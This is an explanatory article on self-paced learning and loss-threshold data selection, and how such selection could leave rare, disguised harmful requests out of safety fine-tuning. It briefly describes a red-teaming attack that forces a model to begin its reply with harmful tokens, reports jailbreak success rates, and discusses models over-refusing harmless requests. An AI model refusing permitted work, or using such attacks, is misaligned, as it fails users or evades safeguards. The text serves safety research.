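# Self-paced data selection and rare hard cases in AI safety training

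## Self-paced learning and safety training data

Self-paced learning is a method of training machine-learning models that starts with the examples a model already fits well and adds harder ones as training goes on. An algorithm scores every example by how badly the current model fits it, trains the model on those that score below a threshold, raises the threshold, and repeats. Its inventors published it in 2010 for use on photographs, DNA sequences and noun phrases. This section is about what would happen if developers applied the same rule to the data they use to make language models safe. Much of that data exists because a model got something wrong, often on a kind of request that few users make.

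Self-paced learning favours examples the model already handles, because it selects only those whose loss is below a threshold. If the threshold rises until it includes every example, the model trains on rare hard cases late, which may do no harm and sometimes helps. If the threshold stops rising or training ends before then, the model never trains on the cases still above it.

### Loss, fine-tuning and DPO

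Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Loss measures how badly the model's prediction fits the answer given for a training example. It is usually the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to that answer. A probability of 0.9 on the right token gives a loss of about 0.11, while a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. The loss for a whole response is the sum or average of its tokens' losses.

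A model's weights are the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside its network. In each training step, the algorithm computes the loss on a small batch of examples and changes each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Examples outside the batch have no effect on that step, so selecting data means deciding which examples influence the weights.

Developers train AI models in stages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts, describes pre-training on a huge and varied body of text, which produces a base model, followed by post-training, which refines that model for use. Fine-tuning is the part of post-training in which developers train the model further on data chosen for a purpose. In supervised fine-tuning, each example is a prompt with an answer to imitate.

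Direct preference optimization, or DPO, uses pairs of answers instead. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced it as a simpler replacement for reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers first train a separate model to predict human preferences. For a prompt x with a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, the loss is

loss = −log σ( β [ log π(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x) − log π(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x) ] )

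Here π is the probability that the model in training gives an answer, and π_ref is the probability under a frozen reference model, usually a copy of the model from before DPO began. The constant β controls how strongly the method penalises drift from the reference model, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the ratio of the preferred answer's probability to the rejected answer's rises, compared with the same ratio under the reference model.

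At the first step of DPO training, the model and its copy are identical, so the bracket is zero and every pair has the same loss, log 2 or about 0.69. A self-paced loss threshold therefore cannot rank the pairs until some training has taken place. DPO also gives more weight to pairs that the model currently orders wrongly, and Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model degenerate. A self-paced threshold on the DPO loss would leave these pairs out.

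### From curriculum learning to self-paced learning

*A Survey on Curriculum Learning* (Wang, Chen and Zhu, 2020) traces the idea of training from easy to hard to early work on balancing a pole on a cart, in which researchers trained a controller on long, light poles before short, heavy ones. *Curriculum Learning* (Bengio, Louradour and colleagues, 2009) named the idea and defined it formally. It defines a curriculum as a sequence of reweightings of the training data in which the weight on any example never falls, the variety of the data grows, and every example has full weight at the end, so a curriculum delays hard examples but doesn't drop any.

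In one of their experiments, they trained a small language model on five-word windows of Wikipedia text and treated windows made of common words as easy. On the first pass they discarded every window containing a word outside the 5,000 most frequent, which left 270 million of the 631 million windows. Each later pass added the next 5,000 words, up to 20,000. They scored the model by the average logarithm of the rank it gave to the correct next word, where lower is better. The curriculum, which deliberately put rare words last, scored 2.78, against 2.83 for training on the full vocabulary throughout. The gain is small but statistically significant. However, the score is an average over all test windows, so it does not separately measure how the model did on rare words.

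Wang and colleagues sum up the evidence on whether curricula help as "yes, but not always." A curriculum also requires someone to decide which examples are easy, and Bengio and colleagues conceded that their definition left much of this to the teacher. Ranking thousands of examples by hand is laborious, and what looks easy to a person may not be easy for the algorithm. Kumar, Packer and Koller therefore used the model's own loss to rank examples in *Self-Paced Learning for Latent Variable Models* (2010).

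Kumar, Packer and Koller were training latent variable models, which have to estimate something that the data do not record. For instance, a photograph may be tagged "deer" without marking where the deer is. The standard algorithm guesses the missing locations, fits the model to those guesses, and repeats both steps with the improved model. Bad early guesses can leave it stuck in a poor local optimum, a solution that no small change improves although a much better one exists elsewhere. The common remedy was to start over from several random points and keep the best result. Their method instead kept the confusing examples out of the early rounds. The first round included more than half the examples, and the procedure could not finish until it had included all of them.

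One of the four tasks used to test self-paced learning was motif finding, which means predicting which DNA sequences bind to a given protein when the position of the binding pattern is unknown. The experiment used five randomly chosen proteins, with roughly 40,000 sequences each, and compared self-paced learning with the standard algorithm over 100 runs. For the fourth protein, average test error fell from 35.42% to 30.84%. For the other four, the differences were at most 0.6 percentage points, and in one case error rose slightly. The likely reason for the large drop is that the standard algorithm got stuck at 50% test error, no better than chance, in 18 of the 100 runs, while self-paced learning did so in only one. The benefit therefore came mostly from avoiding occasional failed runs. Self-paced learning also took longer, at about 1,287 seconds a run against 824.

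The results on photographs are more encouraging for hard cases. On a difficult image of a deer, the standard algorithm ended with its box in the wrong place, while self-paced learning ignored the image in the early rounds and ended with an accurate box. The delay helped because the model had learned roughly what deer look like by the time the image entered training. But this depended on the image entering eventually. Kumar, Packer and Koller also didn't report error separately for uncommon kinds of example, though they had no reason to.

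Later work identified a limitation that matters more for safety. In *Self-Paced Curriculum Learning*, Jiang, Meng and colleagues (2015) contrasted self-paced learning, which the student drives, with a curriculum that an instructor fixes in advance. Self-paced learning cannot use prior knowledge, and they argued that this makes it prone to overfitting. A developer who knows that a certain type of request is dangerous therefore cannot build that knowledge into plain self-paced learning. The method is still used for comparison, as in *Teaching by Failure* (2025), which sets it against a curriculum built from the model's own errors. The paper also warns that loss can be a noisy stand-in for difficulty.

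### What safety data is for

Safety fine-tuning is further training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. Some of its data comes from red-teaming, in which people or programs try to make a model misbehave. Their prompts and the model's responses are called red-team data. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 mentions crowd workers who help improve Anthropic's models through preference selection and adversarial testing. Developers also keep old attacks for testing. OpenAI reran jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) from earlier testing periods against GPT-6 Astra and added new rounds of automated red-teaming.

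A successful red-team prompt is by definition a hard case for the model that failed on it, and training on it is meant to correct the failure. A selection rule that prefers low-loss examples starts with the easy cases instead, so a developer who uses one needs some assurance that it will eventually select the hard ones.

Attack success rate is the share of adversarial harmful prompts that draw a harmful response. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (a different Kumar), measured it on open models that had already lost their built-in refusals. In one attack, they used 400 prompts and forced the model to begin each reply with the first 20 tokens of a harmful answer. GPT-4o-mini judged the results. On LLaMA-3-8B, the attack succeeded 88.2% of the time before safety training and 41.6% after ordinary DPO. The rate depends on the attack as well as the model,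 and a different attack on the same DPO-trained model succeeded 23.6% of the time.

The opposite error is over-refusal, in which a model refuses harmless requests, especially those that look like harmful ones. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", which is harmless despite the word "kill". Researchers measure over-refusal by giving a model such prompts and counting the refusals. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) uses 962 prompts from one benchmark and 214 from another, and counts indirect refusals as well as open ones. Experiments in *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) suggest that stock refusal phrases in the training answers push models to rely on superficial cues. In its example, a model trained only on the reasons for refusing, without the stock apology, still refused the harmful request and answered the harmless one that resembled it.

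Attack success and over-refusal rates need to be read together, since a model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than its predecessor but also over-refused more. Mythos 5.1 rarely over-refused, but it gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. OpenAI has tried to reduce this trade-off with "safe-completions", which trains models to give a safe answer instead of making a yes-or-no judgment about the user's intent. The hard examples include both disguised attacks and harmless requests that resemble them. A data selection threshold that excludes the disguised attacks from training could raise attack success, and one that excludes the harmless requests could raise over-refusal.

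### Rare, hard, mislabelled and high-stakes

People often run these four properties together, and a loss threshold responds directly to only one of them.

A rare case comes from a group that makes up a small share of the training pool. A hard case is one that the current model handles badly by some stated score. Kumar, Smith and Yadav sorted their prompts by type of harm, and their figures after ordinary DPO, pooled over three models, show how far the two can come apart:

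| Type of request | Share of training prompts | Harmful responses in testing |
|---|---|---|
| Child sexual abuse | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Malware and cyberattacks | 2.1% | 24.2% |
| Fraud and deception | 2.5% | 36.2% |
| Privacy violation | 10.0% | 9.8% |
| Other, or not clearly harmful | 10.6% | 51.8% |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 27.4% | 7.1% |

Requests for child sexual abuse material were the rarest type in training, and the models never complied with them in testing. The catch-all "other" group was more than ten times as common and had the highest rate of harmful responses, though some of that may reflect disagreement about what counts as harmful in a borderline request. Still, the types that each made up less than 5% of training prompts did worse as a group, with 29.7% of responses harmful, compared with 16.5% for the rest. Rarity also depends on the dataset, since malware requests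 made up 2.1% of the training prompts but 11.8% of the test prompts.

A mislabelled example has the wrong answer attached. One pair in HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset from Anthropic, begins with a request for Senator Elizabeth Warren's home address. The preferred answer is "Sure, what's your question?" and the rejected one is a polite refusal. The annotators were judging helpfulness, so the label was not exactly a mistake, but for safety training it is backwards. Such labels are common. Kumar, Smith and Yadav found that 87.2% of the rejected answers in that dataset were safe. In PKU-SafeRLHF, where annotators marked the safer of two answers, 82.2% of the preferred answers were unsafe. After filtering both datasets, they kept 10,931 of 92,840 pairs. A model that already behaves well will tend to have a high loss on a backwards pair, so a loss threshold helps by excluding it. Distinguishing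 such a pair from one that is merely hard is a separate problem.

Whether an example is high-stakes depends on its consequences. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines risk as the combination of the probability and the severity of a harm, and loss contains no term for severity. Anthropic judges that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical weapon, so a single bad answer to such a request could matter more than thousands of rude jokes. The request may be easy to refuse, and so have a low loss, if it is worded bluntly. An unusual disguise may give it a high loss, perhaps as high as that of the backwards pair about the senator's address, and a loss threshold would then treat the disguised request and the backwards pair identically.

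## The loss threshold and its schedule

The loss threshold comes from an optimisation problem that Kumar and colleagues set out in 2010. Ordinary training looks for the model parameters that make the total loss over all examples as small as possible. (Parameters are the model's own weights. The other name leaves "weight" free for the examples.) Self-paced learning gives each example i a weight v_i between 0 and 1, and chooses the parameters w and the example weights together so as to minimise

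Σ v_i · loss_i(w) − λ · Σ v_i

The first sum is the total loss, with each example counted in proportion to its weight. Minimising this sum alone has a useless solution, in which every weight is zero. The second sum prevents this by subtracting λ for each example included. In the 2010 notation, λ is written as 1/K, so a large K means a low threshold. The original objective also has a term that penalises extreme parameter values, but it plays no part in selection.

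### The threshold rule

Suppose that the parameters are fixed for the moment and only the example weights can change. Example i then contributes v_i · (loss_i − λ) to the objective. If its loss is below λ, the bracket is negative, and the contribution is lowest when v_i is as large as possible, which is 1. If its loss is above λ, the bracket is positive and the best weight is 0. The rule is therefore

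v_i = 1 if loss_i < λ, and v_i = 0 otherwise.

Fractional weights never help here, because each example's contribution to the objective is linear in v_i and is therefore always lowest at 0 or 1.

When λ = 1, including an answer with a loss of 0.11 lowers the objective by 0.89. Including one with a loss of 4.6 would raise it by 3.6, so that answer is left out. For single-token answers, a threshold on loss is equivalent to a threshold on probability. Setting λ = 0.5 admits answers with a probability above about 61%, λ = 1 those above 37%, and λ = 4 those above 2%.

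### Selecting and training in turn

The best parameters depend on which examples are in, and the best selection depends on the parameters. Kumar and colleagues deal with this by alternating between the two:

1. Hold the parameters fixed, compute the loss of every example, and apply the threshold rule.
2. Hold the selection fixed, and train on the selected examples in the ordinary way.
3. Repeat both steps until they stop improving the objective, then raise λ and start again.

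The second step is ordinary training on a smaller dataset, so the method works with almost any model. Wang and colleagues describe a simpler form that selects data once, trains once, and then immediately raises λ.

The first selection needs a model whose losses already separate easy examples from hard ones. A model with random parameters fits nearly everything badly, so its ranking of examples is mostly noise. The 2010 experiments therefore began with two iterations of the ordinary algorithm on all the data. A pre-trained language model starts from a better position, though its early losses will reflect whatever was common in the pre-training text.

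Kumar and colleagues also stress that easiness is a property of sets of examples. A set is easy if one choice of parameters fits all its examples well. A simple example can still have a high loss if the parameters that fit the other selected examples do not fit it. This is a problem for rare cases, which have few similar examples in the pool.

### Soft weights

With λ = 1, the 0-or-1 rule treats losses of 0.01 and 0.99 alike and losses of 0.99 and 1.01 as opposites. Later versions grade the weights instead. Liang, Jiang and colleagues (2016), in *Exploiting Multi-modal Curriculum in Noisy Web Data for Large-scale Concept Learning*, used a linear scheme to train video classifiers. It replaces the credit term −λv with λ(½v² − v), so that one example contributes

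v · loss + λ(½v² − v)

The slope of this expression in v is loss + λ(v − 1), which is zero at v = 1 − loss/λ. An example gets this weight if its loss is below λ, and a weight of 0 otherwise. With λ = 2, a loss of 0.2 gets a weight of 0.9, a loss of 1 gets 0.5, and a loss of 1.9 gets 0.05.

Linear weights smooth the edge of the threshold but strengthen the preference for easy examples, because a hard example whose loss has just fallen below the threshold gets almost no weight. No other soft scheme can reverse this preference and still count as self-paced learning, since Wang and colleagues' general definition requires the weight to fall as the loss rises and to approach zero for very large losses.

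Some soft weights never reach zero, such as e^(−loss/λ), an example Ma, Liu and Meng (2017) give in *On Convergence Property of Implicit Self-paced Objective*. Some current language-model training uses a similar weight. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) describes a "recently popularized" fine-tuning loss that replaces each token's standard loss, −log p, with −p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct token. The slope of −p is p times the slope of −log p, so each token's usual effect on the model is multiplied by p. Since p = e^(−loss) when the loss is −log p, this is the exponential weight with λ fixed at 1. A token with a probability of 0.9 keeps 90% of its effect, and one with a probability of 0.01 keeps 1%.

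*Beyond Log Likelihood* (2025) compared several such losses and found that −p worked better than −log p on models that were already strong at the task. Training on only the 10% of tokens with the highest probabilities worked better still, and training on low-probability tokens consistently hurt performance. The paper's explanation is that these tokens are mostly noise to a strong model. This probably would not carry over to refusals. When a model is inclined to comply with a disguised request, the opening words of the correct refusal are low-probability tokens, and those are the tokens whose probabilities training most needs to raise.

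### The capped loss

What does a model end up minimising if λ stays fixed? Some of the answer follows from putting the threshold rule back into the objective. An example below the threshold contributes loss − λ, and an example above it contributes 0. Both cases fit the single expression min(loss, λ) − λ. The final −λ is the same for every example and doesn't depend on the parameters, so what remains to minimise is

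Σ min(loss_i, λ)

This is the ordinary total loss, except that each example's loss has a ceiling of λ.

Meng, Zhao and Jiang (2015), in *What Objective Does Self-paced Learning Indeed Optimize?*, proved that the alternating steps reduce this capped total by showing that they are an instance of majorization-minimization. This technique replaces a difficult function with a simpler stand-in that is never below it and equals it at the current parameters, so minimising the stand-in can only lower the difficult function or leave it unchanged. Here the stand-in is the ordinary loss for a selected example and the constant λ for an unselected one. Neither can be smaller than min(loss, λ), and training on the selected examples minimises the sum of the stand-ins.

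For linear weights, the corresponding function is loss − loss²/(2λ), which rises more and more slowly until it also goes flat, at a value of λ/2.

An example on the flat part has a gradient of zero because its loss could rise from 3 to 30 without changing the capped total. The gradient is the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter, and it determines how a training step changes the model, so this example has no effect on the step. It can affect training again only if λ rises or if training on the other examples happens to lower its loss enough.

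Meng and colleagues proved that the capped total never rises, but their proof does not show where the parameters settle. Ma and colleagues later showed that any point where the parameters settle is a critical point of the capped objective, roughly a point where no small change gives a first-order improvement. A critical point is not necessarily the best solution. The theorem also assumes that the weight changes continuously with the loss. Linear and exponential weights meet this condition. The original 0-or-1 rule, which is the simplest version and the one that gives exactly min(loss, λ), does not, because its weight jumps at λ.

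### Outliers and valid rare cases

Meng and colleagues use the flat part to explain why self-paced learning can withstand outliers, which are examples far from the rest. For example, a model might have to predict a single number for ten measurements, nine of them 0 and the tenth 3, with squared error as the loss. Ordinary training leads it to predict the mean, 0.3, which gives a loss of 0.09 on each of the nine and 7.29 on the tenth. With λ = 1, training ignores the tenth measurement and the model predicts 0, which is exactly right for the nine but off by 3 for the tenth.

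If the 3 was a typing error, this is an improvement. If it was a correct reading from an unusual patient, the model is now worse for that patient, whose loss has risen from 7.29 to 9, and only slightly better for the other nine. The losses are the same in both cases, so the threshold rule can't be used to distinguish them. That requires other information, such as a second measurement or a note on where the reading came from.

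Raising λ doesn't immediately undo the exclusion. At λ = 8.5, the capped total is 8.1 for the model that predicts 0.3 and 8.5 for the model that predicts 0, so including the tenth measurement would be better. But the current model predicts 0, which gives the tenth measurement a loss of 9. The rule therefore leaves it out, and training on the other nine gives 0 again. Nothing changes until λ passes 9. *GAGA* (Qu, Li and colleagues, 2022) analyses self-paced learning in terms of partial optima like this one, where neither changing the parameters alone nor changing the selection alone lowers the objective.

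The protection against bad data also depends on the bad examples having high losses. Liang and colleagues tested this on FCVID, a collection of 91,223 YouTube videos in 239 categories. They varied the share of correct training labels and measured mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a classifier ranks correct videos far down its list. With 80% of the labels correct, plain self-paced learning scored 0.586 and training on everything scored 0.592. With 20% correct, the scores were 0.184 and 0.232. Plain self-paced learning was slightly worse than training on everything when the labels were fairly clean and clearly worse when they were very noisy, which is the opposite of what one would expect from the theory. A likely reason is that when four labels in five are wrong, many of the examples that fit best are wrong too. Liang and colleagues' own method, which adds prior knowledge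 from titles, speech and images, scored 0.673 with 80% of the labels correct and 0.496 with 20%.

Meng and colleagues ran a similar comparison on the same videos, with labels taken from their titles and descriptions. Among the top five videos for each category, plain self-paced learning was slightly more accurate than training on everything (0.793 of them correct, against 0.782), but its mean average precision was lower (0.414 against 0.469). A classifier that had learned the typical videos well and missed unusual ones would produce this pattern, but the evidence is only suggestive because the scores do not show which videos it missed.

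### Delay and exclusion

So far λ has been fixed. What happens to a hard example over a whole training run depends on how far λ eventually rises.

The 2010 algorithm only delays hard examples, since it cannot finish until it has included them all. Kumar and colleagues started with more than half the data, reasoning that easy examples usually outnumber difficult ones, and divided K by 1.3 after each round, which multiplies λ by 1.3. A threshold that starts at 0.5 passes 4 after eight increases. The last round runs the ordinary algorithm on the full dataset, and the earlier rounds affect only its starting point, so self-paced learning has the same mathematical guarantee.

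Other users of the method deliberately stop raising λ. Liang and colleagues point out that if λ keeps growing, the model will eventually use every example, which they call "undesirable" because some of the labels are bound to be wrong. They froze λ after about 100 iterations and used a small validation set (data held back from training to compare settings) to tune the stopping point for each classifier. An example whose loss is still above the threshold at that point stays out of training unless its loss later falls. If the validation set contains few or no rare cases, a stopping point that excludes all of them from training can still look like the best one.

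There is little theory to guide the choice of the final λ, and Qu and colleagues note that most people choose it by experience or by trial and error. Too high a value lets in noise, and too low a value leaves the model underfitted, meaning that it hasn't learned enough from the data. Qu and colleagues propose an algorithm that traces how the solution changes across a range of λ, so that a developer can compare stopping points without separate runs. The developer still has to choose one, and the choice will depend on what they measure.

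A rule that always keeps the same share of examples also excludes the rest. Small-loss selection keeps those with the lowest loss, usually to avoid wrong labels, and Selective DPO similarly drops the preference pairs that are hardest for the model. Yang, Zeng and Yang (2026) argue in *The Long-Term Effects of Data Selection in LLM Fine-Tuning* that filtering has a stronger long-term effect than reordering, because the excluded examples contribute no gradient in that stage of training. In their experiments, a model of about eight billion parameters was fine-tuned in successive stages on general instructions, mathematics, code, reasoning and safety, with 25% of the data selected at each stage. Selecting by loss gave a higher score on the current stage than selecting at random (61.9 against 58.2) but a lower score on the model's worst task (43.2 against 49.8). Their selector kept the examples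 with the highest losses, so the experiments don't test self-paced learning, but they do suggest that a filter based only on loss can narrow what a model learns, whether it keeps the highest or the lowest losses.

Many schedules for the threshold fall between immediate full coverage and permanent exclusion. Wang and colleagues list adding a constant to λ each round, multiplying it by a constant, and fixing in advance how many examples each round includes. *Understanding Self-Paced Learning under Concave Conjugacy Theory* (2018) describes a version of the last approach, which sets λ to include a chosen share of the examples, those with the lowest loss, and then increases that share.

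The shape of that growth matters much less for the hardest examples than what happens after the share reaches 100%. Suppose the share starts at 10% and reaches 100% at step 100. If it grows in a straight line, the hardest 5% of examples begin to enter at about step 94. A square-root schedule adds examples quickly at first and then slows down to give the model time on the newest ones, and the hardest 5% begin to enter at about step 90. A geometric schedule spends longer on easy examples, and the hardest 5% begin to enter at about step 98.

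### A worked example

A hypothetical training pool has 1,000 examples: 900 common cases with losses spread evenly from 0 to 1, 80 disguised cases with losses spread evenly from 0.5 to 2.5, and 20 rare cases with losses from 2 to 4. For now, the losses do not change during training. The threshold takes the values 0.5, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the model makes one pass over the selected examples at each value.

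| λ | Common cases selected | Disguised cases selected | Rare cases selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 450 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 900 | 20 | 0 |
| 2 | 900 | 60 | 0 |
| 3 | 900 | 80 | 10 |
| 4 | 900 | 80 | 20 |
| Total passes | 4,050 | 240 | 30 |

Training includes every example by the end, so this schedule delays the rare cases without excluding them. But they receive only 30 of the 4,320 example-passes (0.7%), while making up 2% of the pool. On average, a common case gets 4.5 passes, a disguised case 3, and a rare case 1.5.

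Twenty more passes over the full pool close most of the gap, bringing the rare cases to 430 of 24,320 example-passes, or about 1.8%. If the schedule stops at λ = 2 instead, training never includes the rare cases, even with extra passes at that threshold. It also leaves out twenty of the disguised cases.

The same pool shows that a fixed share can be misleading, because a small cut from the whole pool can remove most of the rare group. A rule that keeps the 98% of examples with the lowest losses sets the threshold at a loss of 2.4 and drops 20 examples. Of these, 4 are disguised cases and 16 are rare ones, which make up 80% of the rare group.

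Linear soft weights make the delay worse. Over the same five thresholds, the rare cases receive about 0.2% of the total weight. Even at λ = 4, when every rare case is included, their average weight is only 0.25, compared with 0.875 for the common cases. The weights become nearly equal only when λ is very large compared with the losses.

How much these shares matter depends on how long each round lasts. The 2010 algorithm trains until the objective stops improving, so the number of earlier passes affects the result only through the starting point for the last round. If the problem has a single best solution and the last round reaches it, the earlier passes make no difference. Fine-tuning a large language model usually ends after a few passes over the data, well before the objective stops improving, so the number of passes directly affects what the model learns.

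The timing of those passes can also matter, because developers usually reduce the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, as training goes on. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) reports a set of experiments in which a model of 630 million parameters trained on 200 billion tokens of web text and then on another 21 billion tokens that included a fixed amount of mathematics. When the learning rate fell throughout this second phase, saving all the mathematics for the end gave a worse final loss on mathematics than starting it earlier and mixing it with web text. When the learning rate was constant, saving the mathematics for the end was best.

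In the worked example, suppose the learning rate falls in equal steps from 1 in the first round to 0.2 in the fifth. Weighting each pass by its learning rate cuts the rare cases' share from 0.7% to about 0.3%. This is a crude measure of influence, since later training can also partly overwrite what a model learned earlier, which favours the examples that come last. The experiments suggest a fairly simple remedy, at least for mathematics. In all 19 comparisons, the best results came from keeping the learning rate high after the new data entered and reducing it only over the last 10% to 40% of the remaining steps. For a self-paced schedule, this would mean lowering the learning rate only after the hardest examples have entered.

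### When the losses move

Real losses change during training, which can help or hurt the rare cases. Wang and colleagues point out that losses generally fall as a model improves, so a rising threshold may admit many hard examples sooner than its designer intended. Suppose that learning from common cases carries over to rare ones and lowers every rare case's loss by 1 after the second round. Ten rare cases then enter at λ = 2 and all 20 by λ = 3. Together they receive 50 passes, about 1.2% of the total, instead of 30.

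Now suppose that training on the common cases raises the rare losses by 1 instead. This could happen if most of the common cases were harmless requests with helpful answers, and the rare ones were similar-looking requests that call for a refusal. Each round of training would make the model more likely to comply, and the correct refusal less probable. The rare losses would then run from 3 to 5. None of the rare cases would enter before λ = 4, when ten of them would get a single pass each, about 0.2% of the total. The other ten would stay above the last threshold. The same schedule that only delayed the rare cases when the losses were fixed would now exclude half of them.

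Wang and colleagues describe a schedule that raises λ in proportion to the model's accuracy and freezes it after a set number of rounds. Overall accuracy mostly reflects the common cases, so λ could rise quickly while the model made no progress on the rare ones, and it could still freeze before they entered training. Setting the number of examples for each round in advance ensures that every example eventually enters, provided the last round uses the whole pool. But a general fall in losses then no longer brings rare cases in sooner. If every loss halves, the ranking stays the same, so a rare case enters earlier only if its loss falls below those of examples ahead of it.

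## Why rare groups enter late or not at all

The worked example assumed that the rare cases had high losses. Real rare groups often do, partly because they are rare. A small group has little influence on each training step, so a model learns it late even when it trains on all the data. A loss threshold can remove even that influence and so keep the group out of training altogether.

Most of the evidence comes from image classification. Each group there is a class, such as one type of skin lesion, and researchers can count how many examples of each class a rule selects. A long-tailed dataset has a few large classes, called the head, and many small ones, called the tail. The imbalance ratio is the size of the largest class divided by the size of the smallest.

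### How ordinary training treats a small group

Ordinary training lowers the total loss, so a small improvement on each of many examples can outweigh a large deterioration on a few. Suppose one training step lowers the loss by 0.01 on each of the 980 common and disguised cases in the worked example, which reduces the total by 9.8. If the same step raises the loss by 0.4 on each of the 20 rare cases, it adds back 8, and the total still falls by 1.8.

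When classes are imbalanced, the common class dominates the first training steps. These steps push the weights towards whatever classifies that class correctly, so performance on the small classes gets worse before it gets better. *A Theoretical Analysis of the Learning Dynamics under Class Imbalance* (2022) calls this the "minority initial drop". *On the Impact of Class Imbalance on the Learning Dynamics* (2026) reports the same pattern across imbalanced datasets. The loss on the minority class mostly rose in the early passes, and accuracy on its training examples fell to zero before recovering. The effect was minimal where the imbalance was mild.

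*Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (2026) tracks the order in which a small network learned four classes of handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. The network learned the common digits first, then began to tell rare digits from common ones, and only later learned to tell the rare digits from each other. If the same happens with safety data, a model might learn that unusual requests differ from ordinary ones before it learns which unusual ones are harmful.

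The recovery happens because examples lose influence as the model learns them. A classifier gives each possible answer a score and converts the scores into probabilities. With a loss of −log p, where p is the probability of the correct answer, an example pushes up that answer's score with a strength of 1 − p. Suppose that early in training p is 0.5 for the 980 other cases and 0.05 for the 20 rare ones. The total push is then 490 from the other cases and 19 from the rare ones. Once p reaches 0.99 for the 980, their total falls to 9.8, while the rare cases' total is still 19. This rough count shows how a small group can eventually have more influence than a large one, although the pushes act on different scores and can partly cancel.

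### The feedback loop

A loss threshold can prevent this recovery. A probability of 0.05 corresponds to a loss of 3.0, so with λ = 1 the rare cases are on the flat part of the capped loss and their total gradient is zero.

A rare group has few examples, so early training does little to lower its losses. When the algorithm selects data, those losses are above the threshold, so the next round trains only on other groups. That round further lowers the losses of the selected examples, while the rare group's losses stay the same or rise. At the next selection, the rare group's losses are still above the threshold and even further from the rest.

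The 2010 algorithm eventually breaks the loop by admitting every example, but a frozen threshold or a fixed share does not.

Wei, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Bias in Sample Selection*, measured the loop on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes of equal size. They gave 60% of the training images random wrong labels, trained a network with small-loss selection, and counted how many images it selected from each class at three stages. As training went on, the best-represented classes gained images and the worst-represented ones lost them, so the selected set became more unbalanced. Between the 100th and 200th passes, the selection came to match the correctly labelled images more closely in the classes that were already well represented and less closely in the others.

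Since CIFAR-100 is balanced, the selection rule created this imbalance by itself. Classes that were hard to tell apart became rare in the data selected for training. Wei and colleagues found the same problem with a rule that drops an example when the model's prediction for it keeps changing. The loop therefore also occurs when selection isn't based on loss, and it could probably arise whenever a model's current performance determines what it trains on next.

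The loop can also break if learning from the common cases carries over to the rare ones. A model that has learned from common requests to consider what someone could do with the answer would probably refuse some rare harmful requests too, but one that has only learned to react to certain words might not.

Training on the easier cases in a rare group can also help the harder ones enter sooner. In the worked example, ten of the 20 rare cases have losses below 3. Once they enter, training on them may lower the losses of the other ten before λ reaches 4. This could happen with 20 variants of one jailbreak but probably not with 20 unrelated attacks, because the cases need to resemble each other.

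### Losses are not comparable across groups

With a single threshold, a loss of 2 counts the same in every group. But an example's loss depends partly on how common its label is, which is unrelated to whether the label is correct.

CIFAR-10 is a similar dataset with ten classes. Researchers often make a long-tailed version of it by making each class smaller than the one before by a constant factor. With an imbalance ratio of 10, the largest class makes up about 24% of the images and the smallest about 2.4%. A model that has learned only these frequencies would have a loss of −log 0.24, or about 1.4, on every image labelled as the largest class and about 3.7 on every image labelled as the smallest, whether or not the label is correct. Selecting only images with a loss below 2 would therefore keep every image wrongly labelled as the largest class and exclude every image correctly labelled as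 the smallest.

The gap between the two losses is the logarithm of the imbalance ratio. It is 2.3 when the ratio is 10 and 4.6 when the ratio is 100.

A real model quickly learns more than frequencies, but the problem does not go away immediately. Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from Long-Tailed Noisy Data with Sample Selection and Balanced Loss*, trained a network for ten passes on this version of CIFAR-10 after making half the labels wrong. Within a class, wrong labels tended to have higher losses than correct ones, as small-loss selection assumes. But images wrongly labelled as the most common class tended to have lower losses than correctly labelled images of the rarest class. Zhang and colleagues therefore select examples separately within each class.

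*CARE* (2026) describes a similar problem with thresholds on confidence, the probability that a model gives to a label. Using one threshold for all classes rejects a disproportionate number of valid tail examples and keeps head examples that are confidently mislabelled. The paper also notes that wrong labels are typically more common in the tail, so admitting more tail examples adds more errors.

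Safety data has responses instead of class labels, but common types of response could have a similar effect. If most training examples are harmless requests with helpful answers, the model will give a high probability to openings such as "Sure". A helpful answer wrongly attached to a harmful request could then have a lower loss than a correct refusal of a rare harmful request. None of the image experiments tests this directly.

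### Co-teaching

Many of the relevant experiments use Co-teaching, a form of small-loss selection designed for data with wrong labels. It trains two networks at once from different random starting points. In each batch, each network trains on the examples that have the lowest loss under the other network. The two networks tend to make different mistakes, so this exchange makes each one less likely to reinforce its own.

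This probably offers little protection to a rare class, because both networks see the same few examples and are likely to find them hard.

Co-teaching's schedule also differs from that of self-paced learning. *Sample Selection with Uncertainty of Losses for Learning with Noisy Labels* (Xia, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes a version of Co-teaching that starts with nearly all the data and reduces the share over the first ten passes. If 20% of the labels are wrong, the share falls to 80% and stays there. So Co-teaching includes the rare examples at the start, when the common classes dominate each step, and may exclude them later, when they would have started to have more influence.

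Zhang and colleagues compared Co-teaching with ordinary training on long-tailed versions of CIFAR-10. The table gives test accuracy at the end of training:

| Imbalance ratio | Wrong labels | Ordinary training | Co-teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20% | 73.0% | 77.5% |
| 50 | 20% | 61.4% | 44.9% |
| 100 | 20% | 54.5% | 38.1% |
| 10 | 50% | 45.9% | 31.7% |
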